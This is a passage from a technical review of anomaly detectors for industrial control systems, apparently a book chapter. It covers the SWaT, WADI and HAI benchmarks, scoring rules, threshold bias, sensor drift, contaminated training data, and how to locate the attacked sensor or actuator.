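Sarfraz and colleagues compared seven published detectors with methods that need little or no training. One of these simpler methods scores each record by its size (the square root of the sum of its squared readings). Another uses the distance to the nearest training record, and a third uses PCA with 30 directions. They also built small networks from single components of the larger designs. The graph and LSTM network in the table has one graph layer and one LSTM layer. The Anomaly Transformer is a published detector that compares two patterns of attention.

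| Method on SWaT | Point-adjusted F1 | Record-level F1 | Range-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Size of the record | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.366 |
| Nearest training record | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.372 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| One-layer linear network | 0.856 | 0.771 | 0.519 |
| One-layer graph and LSTM network | 0.905 | 0.829 | 0.532 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
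| TranAD | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |

The scoring rule changes which of the three published detectors ranks first. The Anomaly Transformer ranks first with point adjustment, GDN on records and TranAD on ranges. PCA beats all three on records and ranges, which agrees with the high PCA scores that Kravchik and Shabtai reported in 2019.

GDN's range-based score is low largely because its precision is 0.42 under that rule, compared with 0.99 when individual records are scored. Nearly every record it flagged belonged to an attack, but many of its separate alarms did not. Sarfraz and colleagues chose the best threshold for each scoring rule, so the two figures may come from different thresholds. PCA's precision was above 0.9 under both rules.

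Four of the seven published detectors, along with the record-size, nearest-record and one-layer linear methods, had record-level recalls between 0.63 and 0.65 and precisions of at least 0.94. The longest attack makes up 63 to 66 per cent of the attack records, so these methods probably found most of it and little else. Sarfraz and colleagues also found that the detectors agreed with one another about which attacks to flag much more than with the labels.

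Sarfraz and colleagues then tested whether the deep networks had learned anything that a linear model could not. They ran each trained network on the training data, fitted a linear model to reproduce its outputs, and used the linear copy as a detector. On SWaT, GDN's F1 changed from 0.810 to 0.808 and TranAD's from 0.799 to 0.800. On a version of WADI, GDN's fell from 0.571 to 0.543, while TranAD's rose from 0.511 to 0.572. They conclude that the added complexity brings little benefit for detection, even if it improves forecasts. Similar F1 scores are weak evidence about SWaT's shorter attacks, which contribute little to the score, but the copies also flagged mostly the same records as the originals.

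The WADI results also depend on which variables researchers keep. With all 127, GDN scored 0.347 and PCA 0.501. With a subset of 112, GDN scored 0.571 and PCA 0.655. PCA scores higher on both versions, but a paper that compared GDN's score on the subset with PCA's score on the full data would rank GDN first. Sarfraz and colleagues say such mismatches are common, and that some papers do not specify which variables they kept.

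None of this rules out a good use for a deep network. A plant that cannot tolerate false alarms might prefer GDN to PCA, for example. Lamberts and colleagues suggest the F0.1 score for such cases, which gives precision much more weight than recall:

F0.1 = 1.01 × precision × recall / (0.01 × precision + recall).

On SWaT, GDN's precision of 0.987 and recall of 0.686 give 0.98, while PCA's 0.965 and 0.733 give 0.96.

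*On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) lists five problems that hold the field back, including a strong focus on complex methods with little justification. The dissertation presents lightweight detectors as an alternative. Sarfraz and colleagues say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable, but they base this partly on a personal communication from Eamonn Keogh, a critic of the field's datasets.

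### How the errors become a score

A detector needs a scoring function to turn its network's errors into a single score, so two papers can use the same network and still report different results. To separate the effect of the model from that of the scoring function, Garg and colleagues combined ten models with four scoring functions and tested them on seven datasets. They found that the scoring function often mattered more than the model.

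A static scoring function compares each error with the errors on the training data, while a dynamic one adapts to incoming data. Suppose a level sensor's errors had a mean of 1 mm and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm in training. A static function then scores an error of 3 mm as four standard deviations above the mean. If the plant has changed a little and recent errors average 2.8 mm with the same spread, a dynamic function scores the same error as only 0.4 standard deviations above the recent mean and raises no alarm.

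Dynamic functions did better overall in Garg and colleagues' tests, but during a long attack the recent errors come from the attack itself, so the detector may adapt to it. SWaT's longest attack would have been a good test of this, but Garg and colleagues seem to have left it out. Their test file has 414,569 records, 35,350 fewer than the full one, and nearly all the missing records belong to attacks. The longest remaining attack lasts 28 minutes. Attacks make up 4.65 per cent of the records in this file, so an alarm that never stopped would have an F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.22 on the full file.

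Sarfraz and colleagues varied only the scaling of the errors, and this was enough to change which method won on SWaT:

| Scaling of the errors | GDN, record-level F1 | PCA, record-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.685 | 0.833 |
| Median and interquartile range | 0.810 | 0.756 |

GDN's score varies by 0.125 across the three rows, about five times the gap between its best score and PCA's. Deng and Hooi designed GDN to use the median and interquartile range, so the other two rows don't represent their detector fairly. But those rows show that replacing PCA's scaling with GDN's would be enough to make GDN look better.

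### Thresholds chosen on the test attacks

In their main comparisons, Kim et al. and Sarfraz et al. both chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1 on the test data, which is a widespread fault. Sarfraz et al. say they were not content with this but wanted to follow the same procedure as the published papers.

The resulting score is the best the detector could have achieved on those particular attacks, so an operator should not expect to match it. A threshold just below the score of one long attack can give excellent results on SWaT but could miss a later attack that causes a slightly smaller disturbance. Reporting only the best score also hides how sensitive a detector is to the threshold. Two detectors may both reach an F1 of 0.80 at their best thresholds, but one may keep most of that score at nearby thresholds while the other loses half of it.

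Choosing among training runs, window lengths and scaling methods in the same way makes the bias worse. Suppose ten versions of a detector are equally good, with an average F1 of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.03 due to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will score 0.83 on average. That gain of 0.05 is larger than most differences between the leading detectors on SWaT.

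A fairer test sets the threshold on normal data that the network did not train on, as Deng and Hooi did for GDN, and uses the attack file only once. However, a single unusual day in the normal data can distort the threshold. Kim and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure that covers all thresholds, such as the area under the precision-recall curve. On SWaT, random scores give an area of about 0.12, which is the share of attack records.

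This measure weakens the case for PCA. In Sarfraz and colleagues' detailed results, PCA's area under the curve on SWaT is 0.744, below GDN's 0.762, so its lead in record-level F1 depends on having the best threshold. The simplest networks still do better than the elaborate ones. A network with a single transformer block reached 0.821, and the one-layer linear network reached 0.797.

But measures that cover all thresholds cannot correct for repeated attempts. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested several replacements for point adjustment on six benchmarks, which did not include SWaT. With one run, a random detector seldom came close to the best real one. By the affiliation score, it reached 90 per cent of the best detector's result on at most 11 per cent of the series. When Lyu kept the best of three random runs, that share rose to a quarter. With measures based on the ordinary AUC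 curve, the random detector needed about nine to eleven runs to reach the same level. With PA%K and the measures based on precision and recall, its results hardly improved on five of the six benchmarks, however many runs it had.

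## When normal operation changes or the training record is contaminated

A good scoring rule cannot help a detector whose training data no longer describe the plant. If normal operation changes after training, which is known as drift, the detector raises false alarms. The detector may also miss attacks if similar ones were present in its training data.

### Drift within eleven days

The SWaT sensor AIT201 measures the conductivity of the water in stage 2, where pumps add salt and other chemicals. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2020), in *DAICS*, report that its readings ranged from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and from 168 to 267 in the test data. Some test readings were therefore far below any in the training data, which may be why the errors of the sequence-to-sequence network for stage 2 rose partway through the attack file and never came down.

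Other devices changed too. The backup pump P102 was off for the whole training week but sometimes ran during normal operation in the attack file. On WADI, one flow meter's highest reading rose from 2.3 to 3.3 cubic metres an hour. In the journal version of their paper, Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2021) add that the datasets' documentation does not explain these changes. They assume the causes were harmless, because the changes appear in records of normal operation and do not match the documented attacks. Some of the changes may still be after-effects of attacks, since SWaT labels the plant's recovery as normal.

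### The area between two distributions

Kravchik and Shabtai wanted a number for how much each variable had changed. They started from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares two cumulative distributions. Let F₁(x) be the share of training readings below x, and F₂(x) the same share for the test readings. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

This overreacts to small shifts. If a sensor always reads 100.0 in training and 100.1 in the test, the gap reaches 1, the highest possible value, although the change is trivial. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore used the area between the two curves:

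K-S* = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx.

For the sensor that moved from 100.0 to 100.1, the area is only 0.1. For AIT201, if we assume for simplicity that the readings cover each range evenly, the average is 261.5 in training and 217.5 in the test. Because the test curve lies to the left of the training curve everywhere, the area equals the difference between the averages, 44 microsiemens per centimetre. Kravchik and Shabtai first scaled every variable to the range from 0 to 1 to compare areas between variables.

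By this measure, the tank level LIT101 hardly changed between the two SWaT files, while AIT201 and several other variables changed a great deal. In BATADAL, the simulated water network, all variables but one changed very little. Kravchik and Shabtai see this contrast as a reason to test detectors on real plants.

They dealt with this by leaving out the variables that had changed most, which removes many false alarms but also reduces coverage. If an attacker made the pumps add too much salt, the conductivity sensor AIT201 should react more directly than any other sensor. A detector without AIT201 would have to detect the attack from its effects on other sensors, and its network could not use conductivity to predict their readings.

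The choice also makes the results look better, because Kravchik and Shabtai compared the training file with the test file. Engineers at a live plant cannot know in advance which sensors will drift, and would probably find out from the false alarms. When only training data exist, Kravchik and Shabtai suggest comparing the first half with the second, which is fair but cannot reveal a change that begins later. They also recommend checking the variables periodically during operation and retraining the model after a significant change.

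### DAICS

Abdelaty and colleagues' detector, DAICS, keeps the drifting variables and updates the model instead. It forecasts sensor readings with a neural network that has a convolutional branch. For pumps and valves, it stores every combination of states that appears in the training data and raises an alarm at any other. SWaT's training data contain only 146 of the roughly 67 million combinations that 26 two-position actuators would allow.

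The sensors are divided into groups, each with its own threshold. A second, smaller network predicts the forecast error from the errors of roughly the past two minutes, and the threshold is

T = T_base + largest predicted error.

T_base is the mean plus one standard deviation of the error on held-back normal data. Suppose T_base is 0.03 and drift has raised the predicted error to 0.05. The threshold is then their sum, 0.08, so an error of 0.06 no longer counts as abnormal. The detector raises an alarm only if the error stays above the threshold for 30 seconds. The method is weak against slow attacks, which also raise the recent errors and therefore the threshold.

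DAICS also learns from alarms that a technician marks as false. The software adds the new combination of pump and valve states to the list. If the alarm came from a group of sensors, it retrains the last layers of the network for that group on a batch of 32 records. This takes less than a second, and the technician needs to understand the plant but not the network.

| | SWaT F1 | SWaT false alarms | WADI F1 | WADI false alarms |
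|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retraining | 0.889 | 645 | 0.804 | 226 |
| Without retraining | 0.777 | 1,251 | 0.562 | 684 |

With retraining, DAICS found 33 of the 36 attacks on SWaT and 14 of the 15 on WADI. The technician would have had to handle 6.6 false alarms an hour on SWaT. Reporting only alarms that lasted at least five seconds cut this to about two an hour, and DAICS still found 33 attacks. A 20-second minimum cut it to about one an hour, but DAICS then found only 28 attacks.

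These scores apply only if the technician never makes a mistake. A recorded dataset has no technician, so the test labels presumably determined which alarms were false. At a real plant, a technician who mistook an attack for a false alarm would teach the network to accept it.

Abdelaty and colleagues also added random noise to the test readings to imitate ageing devices and electrical interference. Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 CNN, which has a fixed threshold, then flagged most records as attacks, and its precision fell to about 0.31. DAICS performed better, although it missed more attacks as the noise grew.

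### Residual energy

DAICS combines a moving threshold with a changing model, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is needed when a plant drifts. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, using the saved residuals of five detectors on each of SWaT, WADI and HAI (15 detector-dataset pairs). GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD are neural networks described in earlier sections. NSIBF combines a neural model of the plant with a Bayesian filter, which revises its estimate of the plant's state as readings arrive. GeCo automatically derives a process model from plant records.

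Shi and colleagues gave all five the same score, the residual energy:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment, and μ is their average in the normal training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each residual normally varies and which residuals tend to rise and fall together. Shi and colleagues call μ and Σ the reference. The energy is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between r and μ. If the reference fits the plant, the average energy of normal records is p/2, where p is the number of residuals.

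With two residuals that have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

e = (r₁² + r₂² − 2ρ r₁r₂) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe have residuals with a correlation of 0.8, because the model tends to misjudge both in the same direction. If both residuals are 2, the energy is (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.72 = 2.2. If one is 2 and the other −2, it is (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.72 = 20. A score based on the largest residual would be the same in both cases, but the energy is much higher in the second because the two residuals usually have the same sign.

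Dividing by the normal variation also makes the energy very sensitive to drift. If a residual has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training and later settles at 0.5, it is 50 standard deviations from its usual value and adds 1,250 to the energy, even if the change is harmless.

### False alarms on SWaT

Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 1 per cent of the normal training records exceeded it. On the normal records of the SWaT test file, GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF exceeded their thresholds 78 to 80 per cent of the time, but GeCo only 1.3 per cent. GDN's energy rose during the recording to about 10,000 times its nominal level.

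GDN's residuals changed considerably between the two files, so a threshold on their energy has to change too. GDN as published would not necessarily raise an alarm on most normal records, because it uses a different score and threshold. Its precision on SWaT was 0.99 in the paper that introduced it.

The next table shows the percentage of attack records each detector found on SWaT and the percentage of normal records it wrongly flagged. In the first results column, both the reference and the threshold come from the training data. In the second, the threshold comes from a recent 12-hour window. In the third, the reference is also updated.

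| Detector | No update | New threshold | New reference and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3 / 79.6 | 16.4 / 10.4 | 35.1 / 1.3 |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6 / 79.2 | 19.5 / 2.0 | 71.2 / 1.4 |
| TranAD | 93.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 7.1 / 2.1 |
| NSIBF | 94.1 / 80.3 | 71.1 / 3.3 | 40.2 / 4.7 |
| GeCo | 68.8 / 1.3 | 16.2 / 0.7 | 5.2 / 1.2 |

Abdelaty and colleagues argued that adjusting the detection settings without updating the model is not enough. The table supports this for FuSAGNet and GDN, which need a new reference, but not for NSIBF, which does better with a new threshold alone. GeCo does best with no changes. The ten-hour attack makes up about 70 per cent of the attack records in this test, so the recalls near 70 per cent may come almost entirely from detecting that attack.

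### How GeCo works

In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues set out to combine the automation of machine learning with the readable alarms of expert systems. According to the abstract, GeCo extracts state-space models from historical process data, so engineers do not have to write the equations.

For a single tank, software could fit a state-space equation such as

next level = level + a × valve − b × pump

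to the normal records, with valve and pump equal to 1 when they are on. If the fit gives a = 0.46 mm a second, an engineer can compare that with the known inflow. If the level then stays constant while only the pump runs, the equation is violated, and the engineer can see which devices it involves. This is a simplified illustration of the approach, not one of GeCo's own equations.

Such a model may perform better under drift if it describes a relation that still holds when the readings move to a new range, as the water balance does. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say they cannot identify the cause of the shift from their measurements.

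Wolsing and colleagues report that GeCo performs as well as rules written by experts. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, GeCo had the highest AUC of the five detectors on SWaT without any update (0.887), but its AUC on WADI was only 0.675. Its average precision on WADI, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.099, not much above the 0.067 that random scores would give, so a stable model of normal operation does not guarantee that attacks will stand out.

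### When to update the reference

Shi and colleagues devised a check for when an update might help. It needs no attack labels. It splits the test recording into one-hour blocks, divides the median energy in each block by p/2, and takes the median of these hourly values. A result below 3 means the reference should stay as it is, and a result above 10 means an update is worth trying. Because the check uses medians, a brief attack has little effect on the result, but a long one can still raise it.

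The values ranged from 0.005 for GeCo on WADI to 78 million for GDN on the same dataset, with none between 3 and 10. Seven detector-dataset pairs had values above 10: GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF on SWaT, and GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD on WADI. All five detectors were below 3 on HAI.

Shi and colleagues recalculated μ and Σ every hour from a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. They paused these updates for up to 24 hours if more than a fifth of the previous hour's records had unusually high energy. The table gives the AUC without updates, then the change that updating caused.

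| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 (−0.012) | 0.450 (+0.335) | 0.889 (−0.054) |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 (+0.073) | 0.458 (+0.316) | 0.897 (−0.086) |
| TranAD | 0.428 (−0.037) | 0.583 (+0.204) | 0.907 (−0.063) |
| NSIBF | 0.836 (−0.002) | 0.886 (−0.063) | 0.838 (−0.013) |
| GeCo | 0.887 (−0.369) | 0.675 (−0.097) | 0.865 (−0.003) |

The mean AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with every pair updated, and 0.809 with only the seven pairs above 10 updated. Shi and colleagues had used the three GDN pairs to choose the limits of 3 and 10, but selective updating still had the highest mean AUC without those pairs, at 0.805, compared with 0.759 for no updates and 0.747 for updating every pair.

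Three detectors on WADI account for nearly all of the gain over never updating. On SWaT, only FuSAGNet clearly improved. All eight pairs below 3 lost AUC when updated. The evidence that needless updates do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the check reliably finds the cases where updates help.

The check also used the complete test recording, which an operator would not have while the plant was running. It did not transfer well to a plant that distils chemicals in short batches. It recommended updates for 17 recordings from that plant, and results improved on five, got worse on eight and hardly changed on four.

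A ten-hour attack explains much of the disappointing result on SWaT. Its records fill most of a 12-hour window, so updating the reference makes the attack look normal. Hourly updates without the pauses lowered FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.848 to 0.709. Pausing raised it to 0.920 but did not help TranAD. When Shi and colleagues excluded this attack from the score, hourly updates without pauses raised the AUC of all four neural detectors by between 0.125 and 0.328.

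Changing the score instead of the reference has the same problem. Shi and colleagues replaced each energy with its rank among the energies of an earlier 12-hour window. On WADI, this achieved 80 to 91 per cent of the improvement that updates gave GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD. On SWaT, it lowered the AUC of the same three detectors by about 0.2, because the window again included data from the long attack.

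### Better predictions with worse detection

An engineer might respond to drift by improving the network's predictions. Shi and colleagues tried this with GDN on HAI. They left GDN's trained weights unchanged and inserted a small network of 2,128 weights, which they trained only on normal data. GDN's prediction error on held-back normal data fell by 27.3 per cent.

Whether this helped detection depended on the reference:

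| | Average precision | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original GDN | 0.573 | 0.671 |
| Improved GDN, new reference | 0.452 | 0.504 |
| Improved GDN, original reference | 0.593 | 0.721 |

Calculating a new reference from the improved network's own residuals made detection worse. A likely reason is that smaller errors in training make later errors look larger. If a residual's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, a later error of 2 on a normal record has an energy of 8 instead of 2. In one of the five HAI test recordings, the energy that only 1 per cent of normal records exceeded rose about tenfold with the new reference. Shi and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

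The same change to GDN on SWaT reduced the prediction error by 15.6 per cent but also lowered the AUC from 0.764 to 0.664. When the reference was calculated from the test file's normal records, the original and modified versions had almost the same AUC, 0.907 and 0.904. A live plant could not use that reference because it requires labels, but the comparison suggests that most of the drop in AUC came from drift between the training and test files. Such drift may also help explain why Inoue and colleagues found that lower training error did not reliably improve detection.

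Better ranking of attack and normal records does not guarantee the expected false-alarm rate either. On HAI, the energy gave GDN an AUC of 0.890, compared with 0.842 for a score modelled on GDN's own. Shi and colleagues then set both thresholds on normal data for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The GDN-style score flagged 0.51 per cent of normal records, but the energy flagged 2.19 per cent. The energy also detected 72 per cent of the attack records, compared with 38 per cent for the GDN-style score, so an operator would have to decide whether the extra detections justified about four times as many false alarms.

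### Attack records in the training data

An updated reference can absorb an attack while the plant is running, but attack records can also get into the original training data. An engineer may merge the wrong files or use a log with missing or misaligned labels. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this contamination harms eleven detectors on SWaT.

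They contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or adding random noise to some normal records. The number of added or altered records was 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the size of the clean training set. The last column of the table shows the lowest F1 across all these tests, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
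|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of the training records nearby | 0.876 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.20 |
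| One-class SVM | Boundary around the training records | 0.814 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Linear reconstruction of one record | 0.813 | 0.77 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | How rare each variable's value is | 0.771 | 0.76 |
| Clusters (CBLOF) | Distance from groups of training records | 0.754 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits that isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.726 | 0.60 |

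PCA, the SVM, HBOS and the isolation forest stayed relatively stable. LOF, ABOD and KNN were among the five best with clean data but fell to about the level of a detector that flags every record. The two neural detectors came in between. Random attack records lowered scores the most. At 1 per cent contamination, they reduced KNN's F1 from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest score at 10 per cent. Noise had little effect, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one strength.

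A few attack records can do a lot of harm in KNN because it scores a record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. Five training records from an attack are therefore enough to make similar records from that attack look normal. With 1 per cent contamination, a training sample of 50,000 records, the size Ozbek and colleagues used for KNN, would contain about 500 attack records. Around 325 of them would come from SWaT's ten-hour attack, or about one for every two minutes of it. PCA is less sensitive because its directions depend on how the data vary as a whole, and 1 per cent of the records usually changes them little.

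Stability alone is not a reason to choose a detector. The isolation forest's F1 did not fall, but at 0.733 it is lower than the 0.79 that a detector could get on the attack file by finding only the ten-hour attack. HBOS found about 66 per cent of the attack records, and the ten-hour attack makes up the same share of them. PCA and the SVM offer a better compromise, and Ozbek and colleagues prefer them for their balance of accuracy, stability and training time.

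The ranking is uncertain because the detectors did not all use the same split of the data. For ten of them, Ozbek and colleagues divided individual records at random into training, validation and test sets. One second of an attack could therefore be in the contaminated training data and the next in the test set, which probably exaggerates how much contamination harms detectors that rely on nearby records. Although the paper describes pooling the normal and attack files, its record counts match the attack file alone. If the team used only that file, the training and test records came from the same days, and drift would hardly have affected the results.

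The LSTM autoencoder needs consecutive records, so Ozbek and colleagues trained it on the first 70 per cent of the normal file and tested it on later data, including the second half of the attack file. They calculated its F1 score over windows of 30 records rather than single records. The attack records that contaminated its training data came from the random split, so some probably came from the second half of the attack file, which was also used for testing.

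Ozbek and colleagues chose the thresholds for all eleven detectors on clean, labelled validation data that included attacks, which a plant with contaminated records might lack. They also selected the final versions of the two neural detectors partly by how well those versions withstood one of the three kinds of contamination, so these scores may be optimistic.

The contamination in these tests resembles careless data handling more than a determined attack. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted detectors based on PCA, so PCA's stability in these tests may not hold against an intruder who chooses the contaminated records. Intruders who can alter a detector's input can also sometimes hide an attack. Frequent retraining gives contaminated records more chances to affect the model, which is another reason to update a detector only when the plant has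 changed.

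## Finding which sensor or actuator was attacked

When SWaT's detector raises a correct alarm, the operator still has 51 sensors and actuators to check, so a short list of likely targets would help. Most detectors can produce one with little extra work because they already compute a residual for every variable. But the device with the largest residual is often not the one under attack.

### Ranking variables by residual

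In SWaT's attack 1, the attackers opened the inlet valve MV101 for almost 16 minutes, although the first tank was already full. Residual ranking divides each variable's error by its usual size and sorts the variables from largest to smallest. These invented figures show how the ranking could change during such an attack:

| Variable | Scaled residual as the valve opens | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
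| Valve MV101 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Flow FIT101 | 12 | 1 |
| Level LIT101 | 0.5 | 9 |

At first the network predicts that MV101, the valve of a full tank, will stay shut, so MV101 ranks first. Soon all the network's recent inputs show the valve open. Because valves seldom move, the network then predicts that MV101 will stay open, and the residual disappears. The flow is also normal for an open valve. Meanwhile the level rises beyond anything in the training data, so the level sensor, LIT101, ranks first even though nobody tampered with it.

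A slow alarm rule makes this more likely. Kravchik and Shabtai's rule raises an alarm only after the score has stayed high for up to 300 seconds, and by then the valve may have dropped down the list.

### Early results on SWaT and BATADAL

In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, Kim, Yun and Kim located 25 of 53 attacked points. The attacked point had the largest residual in 22 of these cases and the second largest in three. By their count, the Kaspersky network of Shalyga and colleagues had located 11. Kim, Yun and Kim's networks correctly picked MV101 in attack 1. In attack 30, they picked the falsified level LIT101 but missed the pump and the valve that the attackers also controlled. Attack 31 was on the level sensor in stage 4, but the networks picked the one in stage 1.

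Kravchik and Shabtai listed every variable whose residual crossed the threshold, not just the one with the largest residual. For attack 1, their convolutional network flagged MV101, FIT101, LIT101 and the pump P101. Across ten attacks that affected the first stage, the list included at least one attacked device in eight. Chance could explain many of these matches, because the stage has only five variables and the lists contained 2.6 on average. A random list of that length would include any given device about half the time. In attack 26, the attackers kept P101 running, and the network flagged every variable in the stage except P101.

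In BATADAL, where the attackers replayed old readings, the convolutional network never ranked the attacked device among the most suspicious. It flagged pressures elsewhere in the water system that depended on the attacked device and that the attackers had not replayed. In four of the seven attacks, however, the autoencoder flagged the tank whose readings or control limits the attackers had changed. In attack 12, which faked a tank level, both networks flagged only pressures. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that their method can locate the area of an attack but generally not its exact point.

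They also argue that historian data alone cannot generally reveal the root cause. A PLC completes its cycle within milliseconds, but SWaT records data once a second and BATADAL once an hour. An attack and the PLC's reaction to it can therefore appear in the same record, which doesn't show which came first. This argument is convincing for reactions by the control program, but less so for water levels, which take minutes to respond. In the log of attack 1, the valve opens well before the level becomes abnormal.

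Kravchik and Shabtai suggest adding network data. Koistinen and colleagues later trained their graph network, STA-GNN, on SWaT's network traffic, including part of the message contents. For 15 of the 22 attacks it detected, it identified the PLC of the attacked stage, but not the individual sensor or actuator.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested whether such methods locate attacks better than residual ranking does. White-box methods use the network's internal gradients. The basic one, the saliency map, gives input xⱼ the score

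Aⱼ = xⱼ × ∂E/∂xⱼ,

where E is the network's squared forecast error, averaged over all variables. Black-box methods change the inputs repeatedly and observe how the output changes. LIME fits a linear model to these trials, SHAP divides the output among the inputs by their average contributions, and LEMNA fits a more flexible mixture of regressions. Each of the three explains a single output, so Fung and colleagues applied them to the forecast with the largest error.

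A small example shows why attribution might help. Suppose a network forecasts a flow of 2.5v, where v is 1 for an open valve and 0 for a shut one, and forecasts that the valve will stay as it is. The log shows an open valve and no flow. The residual is zero for the valve and 2.5 for the flow, so ranking by residual puts the flow meter first. Without the averaging, which does not affect the ranking, the squared error is (0 − 2.5v)² = 6.25v². Its derivative at v = 1 is 12.5, which is the valve's score in the saliency map. The forecast does not use past flow readings, so they score zero.

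The saliency map is right if the attackers falsified the valve's status, and residual ranking is right if they falsified the flow reading. Both attacks produce the same log, so no method could distinguish between them using these two variables alone.

### How far down the list the attacked device is

Fung and colleagues used 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 they created in the Tennessee Eastman chemical-plant simulator. When an attack changed several devices at once, they counted each one as a separate manipulation. Their measure, AvgRank, is the attacked device's place in the list divided by the number of variables, averaged over all manipulations. A perfect method would score close to 0 and a random one about 0.5. On SWaT, a score of 0.2 corresponds to about tenth place.

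They first ranked variables by residual at the moment of detection. The GRU in the table is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

| Detector | Attacked device ranked first | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The first two methods model each variable separately, so when one device disturbs others, they cannot trace the disturbance back to it. The neural networks do better, but an operator who checked only the top-ranked device would usually miss the one that was attacked.

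The attribution methods looked promising in an artificial test where a single altered input caused all the error. For the CNN on SWaT, the saliency map and SHAP gave that input an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 for residual ranking. On the attacks, however, all the attribution methods did worse than residual ranking when applied at the moment of detection, and Fung and colleagues traced much of the problem to timing.

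### The effect of timing

The networks forecast from the previous 50 records. If the alarm comes a few seconds into an attack, nearly all of those records are normal and provide little evidence of which device was attacked. If it comes much later, other devices have reacted and look abnormal too. The CNN detected 103 manipulations, 52 of them within the first 50 records and 41 after more than 100. It detected only 10 in between, when attribution tended to work best.

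The table gives the CNN's AvgRank. The third results column uses a window that begins exactly when the attack does, and the last column uses the same kind of window for attacks the detector missed.

| Method | At the alarm | At the alarm, without early alarms | Window starts with the attack | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual ranking | 0.187 | 0.121 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
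| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

LEMNA improves most with a well-timed window, but an operator does not know when an attack began. The method may therefore be more useful in a later investigation, when engineers can try different windows on the historian data. It ranks the attacked device well even for attacks that raised no alarm, if someone already suspects the right period.

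### Which attacks are hardest to locate

With the window placed at the start of the attack, the CNN's AvgRank also depended on the type of device:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Every method performed poorly with on/off actuators such as MV101. A score of 0.29 corresponds to about fifteenth place on SWaT. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods do badly because they treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. Small manipulations were also harder to locate than large ones. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.070 for attacks on one device to 0.252 for attacks on several.

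An attacker can make the manipulated sensor harder to identify by changing its reading gradually. In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues moved a sensor reading gradually to its false value instead of setting it at once. The CNN took 1,232 seconds on average to raise an alarm, up from 200. LEMNA's AvgRank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than chance, while that of residual ranking worsened only from 0.075 to 0.147. Five cases are few, but they suggest that LEMNA's advantage depends on the abrupt changes common in public datasets.

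### Combining the methods

Since residual ranking works better for sensors and attribution for many actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. Let r, s and l be a device's normalised scores from residual ranking, the saliency map and LEMNA. The combined score is

r + s + l for a sensor, and r + β(s + l) for an actuator.

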